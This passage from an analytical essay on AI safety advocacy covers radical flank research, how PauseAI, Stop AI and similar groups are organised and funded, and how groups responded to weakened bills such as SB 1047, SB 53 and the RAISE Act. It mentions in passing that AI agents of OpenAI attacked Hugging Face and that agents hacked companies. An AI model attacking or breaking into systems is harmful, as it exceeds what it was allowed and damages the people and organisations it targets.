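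Outside events also helped the League. A new federal income tax made the government less dependent on alcohol taxes, and the war with Germany turned many people against brewers with German names. Both fit Goldstone's view that groups succeed when circumstances change.

After winning Prohibition, the League became much less willing to compromise. It resisted proposals to legalise beer and light wine during the 1920s, and the country repealed the whole amendment in 1933. A milder law might have survived, though we can't know. A group that holds out for everything can lose what it has already gained, even when it is in a strong position.

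### Radical tactics and radical demands

The worked example includes only one group. In practice, one group may refuse an offer while another accepts it. The refusal may make the group that accepts look more reasonable to the public (a positive radical flank effect) or guilty by association (a negative one).

The idea comes largely from Herbert Haines's 1980s research on the civil rights movement. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* cites the NAACP as the best illustration. More confrontational groups emerged in the early 1960s, and over the next several years contributions to the NAACP increased tenfold. White officials who had considered the NAACP too radical in the 1950s could now compare it with groups they considered more radical. But the whole movement was in the news then, and the NAACP might have raised much more money anyway.

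Experiments can deal with this problem. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about one group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group and rated their support for it.

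In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group afterwards. The two experiments used different scales, so only figures within the same column are comparable.

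| What the other group was like | Support for the moderate animal rights group | Support for the moderate climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation on average. Radical demands had no detectable effect on support in either experiment, though they did make people identify somewhat more with the moderate animal rights group. The researchers argue that violence or damage makes the moderate group's tactics look less radical, so people identify with it more. Participants who read about radical tactics were no less supportive of the wider cause.

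A group that refuses a compromise but lobbies politely has a radical demand and moderate tactics, so it belongs in the third row of the table. The experiments give little reason to think that such a group helps its moderate allies. A radical demand also seems to reduce support for the group that makes it. In the animal rights experiment, a demand to end all use of animals for food cut support for the group making it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the fall that radical tactics caused. That demand was extreme, though, and people might react less strongly to a demand for a pause on AI training.

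A public refusal also differs from a line in a mission statement. Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more than demands because people see tactics as real events, whereas groups word their demands to make themselves look good. A well-known group denouncing a bill at a press conference is also an event, so it might make a group that supports the bill look more moderate, though the experiments didn't test this.

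The studies also had two features that probably favoured a positive result, both of which the researchers acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast, and nobody tried to link the moderate group to the radical one. A company that wanted to defeat an AI bill would have good reason to make that link.

### Tests around real protests

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil activists climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for most of a week. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, had commissioned surveys of the same people before and after the protests, and 1,415 people responded to the second. Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the survey, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have become more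 supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007). Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024.

The effect was small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each one-point rise in awareness was associated with a 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Awareness can therefore account for only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support. A United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight, and people who followed the news about it would have heard more about both groups. The organisation replies that the conference news should also have increased their support for climate policies, yet greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for those policies. This is a fair answer, but it can't entirely rule out the conference as a cause, because following the news might affect opinions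 of a familiar charity more than opinions of a tax.

The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no such benefit in an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies. Extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate group. The French study compared protests with a control condition, while Simpson and colleagues compared a radical group with a second moderate one, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the French sample was nearly three times as large, so the positive radical flank effect is far from established even for tactics.

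Studies of the wider cause also disagree, mostly within a narrow range:

- Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, asked about 1,700 volunteers in Germany to read a news report about a climate protest, which took place either in a park or on a blocked street. People disliked the blockade, but it did not significantly change their support for the protesters' demands. Two thirds of the participants were men, and the sample did not represent the country.
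- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Extreme tactics damaged opinions of the activists, with no evidence of less support for the wider movement.
- Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, gives preliminary results from a British trial that used 100 real news articles. Compared with 649 people who read nothing, the 2,573 who read an article were 3% more likely to support environmental policies, from a baseline of 47%. They were also 5% less likely to call themselves environmentalists, from a baseline of 54%.

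Just Stop Oil is useful for separating tactics from demands because its tactics were radical but its main demand was fairly mainstream. It wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, which the Labour Party also proposed. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, surveyed 250 people in July 2023. They found that 83% had heard of the group but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately, so most of the others can't have been judging the group by its demand. Only about 14% of newspaper articles that mentioned the group also mentioned licences.

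The group announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won its demand. Berglund and colleagues think it helped make licences a political issue but had no discernible effect on public opinion about them. They say nobody can know whether the parties would have acted differently without it. By then, courts had sentenced five of its activists to four to five years in prison. A cautious group could have kept the same demand and faced much lighter penalties.

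Applying any of this to AI requires an analogy with animal rights or climate change. Cathy Rogers, a consultant who worked with Social Change Lab, makes that analogy in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), recommending that AI safety groups use a variety of strategies and tactics, as climate groups do. But Social Change Lab cautions that a positive flank effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. Most British adults already knew of Friends of the Earth. A voter who has never heard of any AI safety group can't compare them, so one group's refusal to compromise may not change his view of the others.

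Legislators and their aides are more likely than survey respondents to tell the groups apart, and they may react differently. A legislator who faces a group that demands a pause might be relieved to work with one that asks for transparency, or might decide that the whole subject is not worth the trouble. The experiments measured public support, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

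## How are AI safety groups organised, and who controls their demands?

AI safety groups range from a few activists who have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices to an institute that spent $17 million in 2024. The table compares nine of them. PauseAI is an international federation, legally separate from PauseAI US. Stop AI practises civil disobedience. ControlAI lobbies politicians. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects superintelligence to kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

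Most of the figures for PauseAI date from mid-2026, when da Rui and Fournes appealed for money in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. PauseAI gave the figures for FLI and ControlAI in the discussion of that appeal.

| Group and date | Staff and volunteers | Budget and main funders | Who decides | Full demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, mid-2026 | Paid executive team and several country organisers; volunteer groups in more than 15 countries | Under $600,000 in total since 2023; FLI is one funder | Executive team, under an unpaid board | A pause on the most powerful AI until binding international safety standards exist |
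| PauseAI US, late 2025 | Three staff; volunteer local groups | About $440,000 a year; individual donors and some grants | Led by its founder, Holly Elmore | A treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe to proceed |
| Stop AI, late 2025 | A small number of activists | – | – | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of roughly human ability |
| ControlAI, 2025–26 | Paid staff | About ten times PauseAI's budget | Staff leadership | A ban on developing superintelligence |
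| MIRI, 2025 | Paid staff | – | Staff and board | An international halt to work towards superintelligence |
| FLI, 2024–25 | Paid staff | $17 million spent in 2024 | Staff and board | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, 2025 | Paid staff | – | Staff and board | Laws against catastrophic AI risks |
| Encode, 2025 | Paid staff and young volunteers | – | Staff and board | Legal safeguards, including transparency rules |
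| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 2025–26 | Paid staff | – | Staff and board | Federal rules that go further than disclosure |

(A dash marks a gap in the table, not a figure that the group keeps secret.)

Six of the nine groups want some kind of halt, and three of those six (ControlAI, MIRI and FLI) have few or no volunteer chapters. Encode, which young volunteers built, asks for less than any of them. Whether a group relies on volunteers is therefore a weak guide to how much it demands.

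### Who controls PauseAI's demand

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 by setting up a chat server for volunteers. Two years later PauseAI had over 600 members, announced a grant from FLI and advertised four paid jobs. Until the end of 2025 about twenty people shaped its direction, with a different subset at each meeting. A small executive team, which PauseAI describes as its decision-making body, has since replaced them. The team consists of a chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and directors for organising and communications. The board approves strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders can advise through a council.

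Volunteers still do most of the work, and PauseAI describes most of its national groups as volunteer-run. Under the Federation Charter that PauseAI (2026) issued in March, groups and chapters have "significant local autonomy" but share a common mission and message. They can add to the federation's public positions but can't contradict them.

Volunteers do PauseAI's work, but it makes decisions like a professionalised organisation. If a legislator offered it a compromise, a few paid staff and an unpaid board would decide how to respond. Fournes therefore could not truthfully tell the legislator that his members would vote the offer down. Schelling and Putnam expected member-run groups to gain a bargaining advantage from being able to say this.

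The members could still leave, and some chapters could leave together. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, so it could probably survive alone. A group of eight people in a smaller city probably could not, because it uses the federation's website and leaflets.

### Staff-run groups that want a halt

Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls ControlAI the most professionalised of the activist groups. ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup. It has run advertising campaigns, flown a blimp over the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but it does not organise demonstrations.

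ControlAI is run by professionals but wants a ban on superintelligence, so the contrast between stubborn volunteers and pliable professionals is too simple. The ban would last longer than PauseAI's pause, though it might allow more training in the meantime. ControlAI's polite methods also don't show that it is willing to compromise. It uses moderate tactics for a radical demand, a combination that had no detectable benefit for moderate allies in Simpson and colleagues' experiments.

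Professionals can also build something that looks like a volunteer movement. Irreplaceable, a campaign launched in August 2026, wants AI paused and under public control. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, it offered organisers $2,000 a week to help students plan walkouts at more than 100 colleges. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and its public pages list no donors. Protos is openly hostile to the campaign, and paying organisers doesn't make the students' views insincere. But the arrangement resembles the National Council of Senior Citizens in the 1960s, which had staff and money before it had members. If Irreplaceable were offered a compromise, its unnamed donors might influence its answer more than the students who walked out.

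### Coefficient Giving and the Center for AI Policy

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, as Transformer discloses.) Epoch AI studies trends in AI, and its *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026. That grant is about 38 times what PauseAI had received in three years.

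Advocates have complained for years that funders neglect their work. One of their main examples is the Center for AI Policy, which wanted the government to license the most advanced AI systems and closed in 2025 after Jason Green-Lowe's appeal for donations failed. Green-Lowe thought the field spent far too much on research compared with advocacy. Research is expensive, though, and a large grant for measuring AI progress does not mean the funder decided against activism.

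The closure shows that a professional group can disappear when a few donors refuse to fund it, as the theory of dependence on funders implies. It is much weaker evidence that donors punished the group for being too firm. They may have thought its lobbying was ineffective, or preferred another group that did similar work. The Center also welcomed partial measures, so it was not the most uncompromising group in Washington.

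### Elmore's charge

Holly Elmore organised effective altruists at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, before she left to campaign for a pause in AI development. She says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons for not considering a pause, and that she now believes it was serving Anthropic's interests. She also thinks that people who trained for technical safety work find reasons to dismiss a pause because they want jobs at AI companies or good relations with them. She adds that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low attendance as evidence that protest doesn't work.

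Open Philanthropy and Anthropic had close ties. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. These ties make a conflict of interest plausible, but they can't show why a grant officer turned down a particular proposal. Moskovitz has since put a large holding of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, which partly addresses the suspicion that he stood to profit, but not the suspicion that friendships and careers influenced grants.

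Other effective altruists have a simpler explanation, which is that people differ over funding because they disagree about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. They also point out that Elmore's group did well in the 2024 vote where Effective Altruism Forum users chose charities to support, although it narrowly missed the prize money. Elmore replies that most of the voters neither control grants nor work at AI companies. The distinction seems fair, and it narrows her charge to a relatively small group of funders and professionals.

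Jaan Tallinn's record is evidence against the charge. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round, but he also helped found FLI and signed its letter asking for a pause, so an investor in an AI company can evidently support slowing it down. But Tallinn is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a commenter in the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* claims that this fund blocked all grants for advocacy. The commenter says the fund also excluded anything resembling a call for violence, defined broadly enough to include jokes told by fictional characters. If these claims are correct, concern about reputation may explain some refusals better than loyalty to a company does.

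### Does independence from funders make a group firmer?

The groups that demand a halt get little of their money from Coefficient. PauseAI has relied partly on FLI, whose own fortune came mostly from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021. ControlAI has no support from Coefficient and has published a criticism of it more than 500 words long. According to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore could leave her job because individual donors gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each, and she also received a grant from a small fund called Lightspeed. Groups that demand a halt are therefore better distinguished by their independence from Coefficient than by their reliance on volunteers.

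The match may arise from funders' choices about which groups to support. If Coefficient doesn't want to fund pause campaigns, the groups running them will have other funders whether or not independence affects them. MIRI's history fits this explanation only partly. It received $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and began campaigning for an international halt several years later, so a large grant did not permanently moderate its demands. But the money had largely stopped by then, and MIRI might have been slower to change if it had still needed the grant renewed.

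Groups funded by money from the AI industry aren't always moderate. Pull the Plug, a British group that interrupts industry events, has an anonymous backer who works in AI, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The backer's identity is one of the few facts about these groups that is clearly not public. Members who can't find out who pays for their group can't judge whether the funder influences it.

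What a group's funder wants may matter more than whether the group has a funder. FLI wants something close to what PauseAI wants, so the grant gives PauseAI no obvious reason to weaken its demand. If FLI accepted a compromise, PauseAI would have to choose between following a major funder and looking for another. Da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraising director so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". Depending less on any one grant would make it harder for a single donor to change PauseAI's position.

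All of this evidence concerns what groups ask for, not whether they keep asking for it when offered a compromise. A group can have independent funding and a large demand but still have a leader who would accept the first reasonable offer.

### The split with Stop AI

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and founded Stop AI in 2024. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, reports that they shared an interest in civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. According to PauseAI, they founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal action. Police arrested Reichstadter and two others in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September he began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

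PauseAI kept its full demand after these hardliners left, contrary to what Hirschman's theory would suggest. This was probably because the quarrel was about tactics. PauseAI lost some of its most committed activists over its rule against illegal action, but nobody had to vote on the demand.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices because of reported threats from a person linked to Stop AI. Transformer reports that Stop AI accused a senior member of renouncing nonviolence and of assaulting a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began, although PauseAI had co-organised a protest with him the year before.

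Volunteer groups are especially exposed to this problem because people can act in their name without being employed by them, but professional organisations face it too. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired a podcast host, John Sherman, to run its public engagement, then learned that he had called burning down AI labs the proper reaction to the risks. It quickly parted ways with him. A volunteer network has no contract to end in such a case, so it has to persuade journalists that someone they saw at its last protest no longer belongs to it.

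### PauseAI and PauseAI US

The split between PauseAI and PauseAI US was about how to treat people who work at AI companies. Elmore has written, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." She has called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees, including those who work on safety. She has also attacked other AI safety advocates by name, one for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present. He complained that she had compared him to a defender of slavery.

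In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders. In a statement that commenters quote in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it allowed criticism of harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character as contrary to nonviolence. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organisation's name.

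Others thought PauseAI's principle was bad, even if the separation was justified. A movement that wants to stop AI companies may need to argue that a particular chief executive can't be trusted, and a rule against discussing character would prevent it from doing so. One of Elmore's defenders used a radical flank argument: her harshness makes it easier for others to criticise AI researchers. A sceptic answered that similar condemnation hadn't worked well in the animal rights movement.

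Both organisations kept demanding a pause, so the split did not weaken the full demand. It could still affect how they respond to an offer of compromise, though for now this is only a guess from how they talk. Someone who thinks it is wrong even to befriend AI company employees will find it hard to endorse a law those companies helped write. PauseAI's statement refers to "the people we're trying to bring to the table", which suggests more willingness to bargain.

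The dispute also confused outsiders. PauseAI US had been a separate Californian corporation since January 2024, but PauseAI still listed Elmore among its national leaders after Fournes became chief executive. A congressional aide who reads an angry post from either group is unlikely to check which one wrote it.

### Recruits with other worries

A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other problems with AI. He said the chapter works to keep its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction.

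Alliances make it harder for a group to control its demands. In February 2026, PauseAI organised a London march with Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. The march peaked at about 300 people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Fournes telling the marchers that they came from different backgrounds but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Slowing down is a weaker demand than a pause, and a politician could meet it without stopping any AI development.

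The participants disagree about what happened at the assembly that followed. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present-day harms moved towards a pause of their own accord. An attendee replied that nobody at the assembly had changed their mind and that the organisers had agreed on the pause before the march. The same attendee noticed that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction. A group can evidently keep calling for a pause even when its speakers leave out the reason for it.

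PauseAI also recruits through other concerns. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with unemployment and moves on to catastrophic risk. In France it attracted six partner organisations and collected more than seventy testimonies. PauseAI US has tried something similar with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose AI work is mostly about digital copies of performers. Elmore, in *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*, describes adding extinction risk to the union's concerns. These alliances bring in people a lecture on superintelligence would not reach. But an illustrator who joins because of her job might be satisfied by a compensation fund and lose interest in a pause.

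Such recruits can't vote to drop PauseAI's demand, because the executive team controls it. Staff control may make the group hold to its demand more firmly, as in Jenkins's study of the National Council of Churches, as long as the staff care more about extinction than the recruits do.

### Short funding

Da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI's money would last until October 2026 and that it needed at least $300,000 a year to survive. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, put the UK group's costs at about £100,000 a year. The global organisation had paid all of these costs but could not promise any funding after June 2026.

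Both outlasted these dates in some form. The Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted in October describes PauseAI as active in 17 countries. Volunteer sign-ups had doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. In November, PauseAI UK led hundreds of people through London, according to News' *‘Risk of human extinction’* (2026). The march doesn't prove that the group's finances are secure, since volunteers can march while its office is closing.

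New volunteers don't replace money, because somebody has to train them. Da Rui and Fournes say that people were already arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in. They also admit that early local groups sometimes ended because one or two key volunteers became busy or moved away. This is the burnout theory on a small scale, and the demand for a pause ended in those places without anyone offering a compromise.

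### Who might take over the movement

The appeal for money prompted a debate in 2026 about co-optation. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who still favours campaigning for a halt, passed on an argument he had heard against it. It holds that if inexperienced activists persuade millions of people that someone must stop AI, more skilful political actors will take control of that support and use it for their own ends. For example, AI companies could set up a sham self-regulator, win seats on the panel that approves research, block competitors and exempt their own work as "safety research". His historical example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to restrain American railways but may have ended up helping them to suppress competition.

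Another commenter answered that even this would be no worse than no regulation, because fewer companies would be racing. Benson-Tilsen replied that it could be worse if it entrenched the remaining companies or left China alone in the lead. Some people in the original discussion preferred private diplomacy because they thought it was harder for outsiders to capture. But a few diplomats can also be captured, and fewer people could notice if they were.

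Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge the danger and say they designed PauseAI to resist it. Chapters use its name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke. Members sign a code of conduct, and local groups pass important press requests upwards. The organisation avoids party politics and trains its volunteers to expect manipulation. It also planned to control the websites and social media accounts that chapters use, but had not finished arranging this by mid-2026.

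The demand itself, which da Rui calls "tamper-evident", is the protection most relevant to compromise. A simple demand for a pause should make dilution visible, as a broken seal shows that someone has opened a medicine bottle. If a bill let three approved companies go on training larger systems, members could see that it was not a pause. Pre-emption was a workable red line for anti-smoking groups for the same reason.

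PauseAI's demand is less well protected on the terms for ending a pause than on the call to start one. Its charter calls for a pause until "binding international safety standards are in place", but standards can be binding without being strict. Companies that failed to prevent a pause could try to write the standards that would end it. Da Rui and Fournes also call the pause "an instrument" and say they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe. That is sensible if they are right about the better way, but it lets the leaders replace the demand in good faith, and members have no vote to stop them.

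| Protection | Nearest thing to a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on illegal action | Stop AI's founders wanted civil resistance | They left, and the ban stayed |
| Control of the name | The quarrel with PauseAI US | PauseAI issued a public statement; the American group was a separate corporation |
| A precise demand | The February 2026 march with Pull the Plug | The march officially called for a pause, but speeches were looser |
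| Watchful volunteers | An Australian volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies | A representative of another chapter warned within minutes that companies could exploit them, as they had in climate campaigns |

No company or legislator offered PauseAI part of what it wanted in any of these episodes. Dario Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would come closer to testing whether the group's demands survive compromise, because a politician could easily call its possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days a pause.

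## What have AI safety groups done when offered less than they asked for?

Legislators have offered AI safety groups less than they wanted several times since 2024, usually by weakening a bill that the groups already supported. This makes their responses hard to classify. A group that helped write a bill in February and still backs it in August, after a committee has weakened it, has accepted a compromise but has no particular reason to say so. Responses to offers from Congress have been easier to classify, because accepting those offers clearly meant losing state AI laws.

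### California's SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered only the largest models, which later versions defined partly by a training cost of more than $100 million. It would have required a company to be able to shut such a model down and to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a disaster, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. A new state agency would have supervised the companies, and anyone who lied to it could have faced prosecution for perjury. The attorney general could have sued a company for unsafe practices before they hurt anyone.

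On August 15 the Assembly's appropriations committee removed the new agency and the perjury penalties. It changed "reasonable assurance" to the weaker standard of "reasonable care", and it stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties unless a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in a July letter that offered its support in return. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

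The three sponsors kept supporting the bill, which still required companies to be able to shut models down and to hire outside auditors every year. PauseAI US, which was demanding a pause in training, appears to have urged its supporters to back the bill too. If so, it gave first-step support, because it kept demanding a pause afterwards.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size, regardless of their use, and might give the public a false sense of security. The amendments had satisfied a committee and softened one company's position, but they did not win over the governor, whose signature the bill needed. In Putnam's terms, the deal lay outside the ratifier's win-set. Newsom would probably have vetoed a stronger bill too, so his veto doesn't show that the sponsors should have refused the amendments.

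### SB 53 and what it left out

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In June, an expert group that Newsom had asked for advice recommended more openness from AI companies, and Wiener then added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. His July text also required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement in September, shortly before the final vote. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

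The sponsors of SB 53 again supported the bill as a first step, but they had made most of their concessions before Wiener wrote it. A group that wants a governor's signature has little reason to send him the text he has just rejected. The sponsors lost only the audits between the July and September versions of the bill, but compared with SB 1047 they also lost the duty of care and the shutdown requirement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53, though this doesn't show that it thought the bill too weak, since groups choose which bills to sponsor for many reasons.

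The table compares the two California bills with New York's RAISE Act, which changed a great deal after the legislature voted on it.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, final form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | None beyond following the company's own published plan | No release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None beyond following the company's own published plan |
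| Outside audits | Annual | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes had already dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts. They kept a ban, which SB 53 lacked, on releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

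A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes changes its leaders have agreed to. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the RAISE Act with the text of SB 53. More than 150 parents asked her to sign it unchanged, in a letter organised by ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog that campaigns against large technology companies. Hochul and the legislature agreed on a compromise that keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates an office to oversee AI companies, but drops the rule against releasing dangerous models and cuts the largest fine by 90%. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

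New York's experience is some of the best evidence for lock-in in AI policy, though the weak law was California's. SB 53 gave Hochul a respectable model for a milder law and let her argue that companies should face the same rules in both states. Encode and its allies had not agreed to anything in New York when they supported SB 53, but their success in California probably made the stronger New York text harder to defend. Hochul might have weakened the act anyway. Technology companies were lobbying against it, and that same month President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

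The lead lawmakers behind three state laws still considered the subject open. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on September 3, they wrote that protecting the public had become "even more urgent" and called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot".

### Auditors without compulsory audits

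California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying the state can't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". Despite the article's headline, the laws do not require any company to have an audit. They regulate the auditors, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with Californian law must register with the state, have no financial ties to the companies they audit, and keep reports for at least ten years. Auditors who want a stronger credential can apply to become "independent verification organizations".

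OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the laws. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have given privately certified companies a defence against some injury lawsuits. According to Mondaq, an audit can still help a company limit its liability under the final laws, so a company that expects to be sued may choose to have one. AI safety groups' positions on the final text are much less well documented than the companies'.

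A group that wanted compulsory audits in 2025 could reasonably support these laws as a first step, because a legislature can't require audits until there are people competent to do them. The laws also help a group that wants a pause, since someone would have to check whether companies had met the conditions for ending it. But as long as audits are voluntary, only careful companies will buy them, and the public may assume that the state has checked them all.

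Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. California went from a veto to a disclosure law to registered auditors in two years. That progression supports the view of those who accepted SB 53 as a first step, although the attack on Hugging Face in July probably influenced Newsom more than anything in SB 53 did.

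### Federal duties in exchange for state powers

The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 offered several things that safety groups had failed to get from California. Large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

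In return, safety groups would have had to accept a three-year bar on state laws about how companies build AI models, although states could still have regulated how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan's office described the existing state laws on frontier safety as "federalized", but the bill did not distinguish this from pre-emption. The draft would also have ruled out a state pause on large training runs, because a pause would regulate development. Groups that hoped to win a pause in one state first, as anti-smoking groups had won their first laws in cities, would have lost that route.

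The audits and the bar on state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date makes such a bar more tolerable for a group that can wait, but one that expects dangerous systems within three years has little reason to treat the bar as temporary.

ARI refused the draft. Its president, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said the bill turned the current floor of state laws into a federal ceiling, and called this a "generational mistake". Earlier that week, before Trahan published the text, ARI had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". ARI's opposition to such a ban is probably the clearest red line any AI safety group has drawn, because ARI announced it in advance and anyone could check whether the bill crossed it.

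The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, gave a more mixed answer. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its pre-emption. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". This implies a stronger bill could justify overriding the states, so his answer is closer to conditional support than ARI's was. But his condition is hard to apply, because people who disagree about the bill will also disagree about how much it protects.

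The more than 130 groups that signed Demand Progress's letter refused outright. In a passage that Orlando Advocate quotes, they argued that states had deliberately kept their AI laws consistent, so the "patchwork" that companies complained about had not appeared. Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act support this claim, so although they weakened New York's law, they also gave the signatories a good answer to the main argument for pre-emption.

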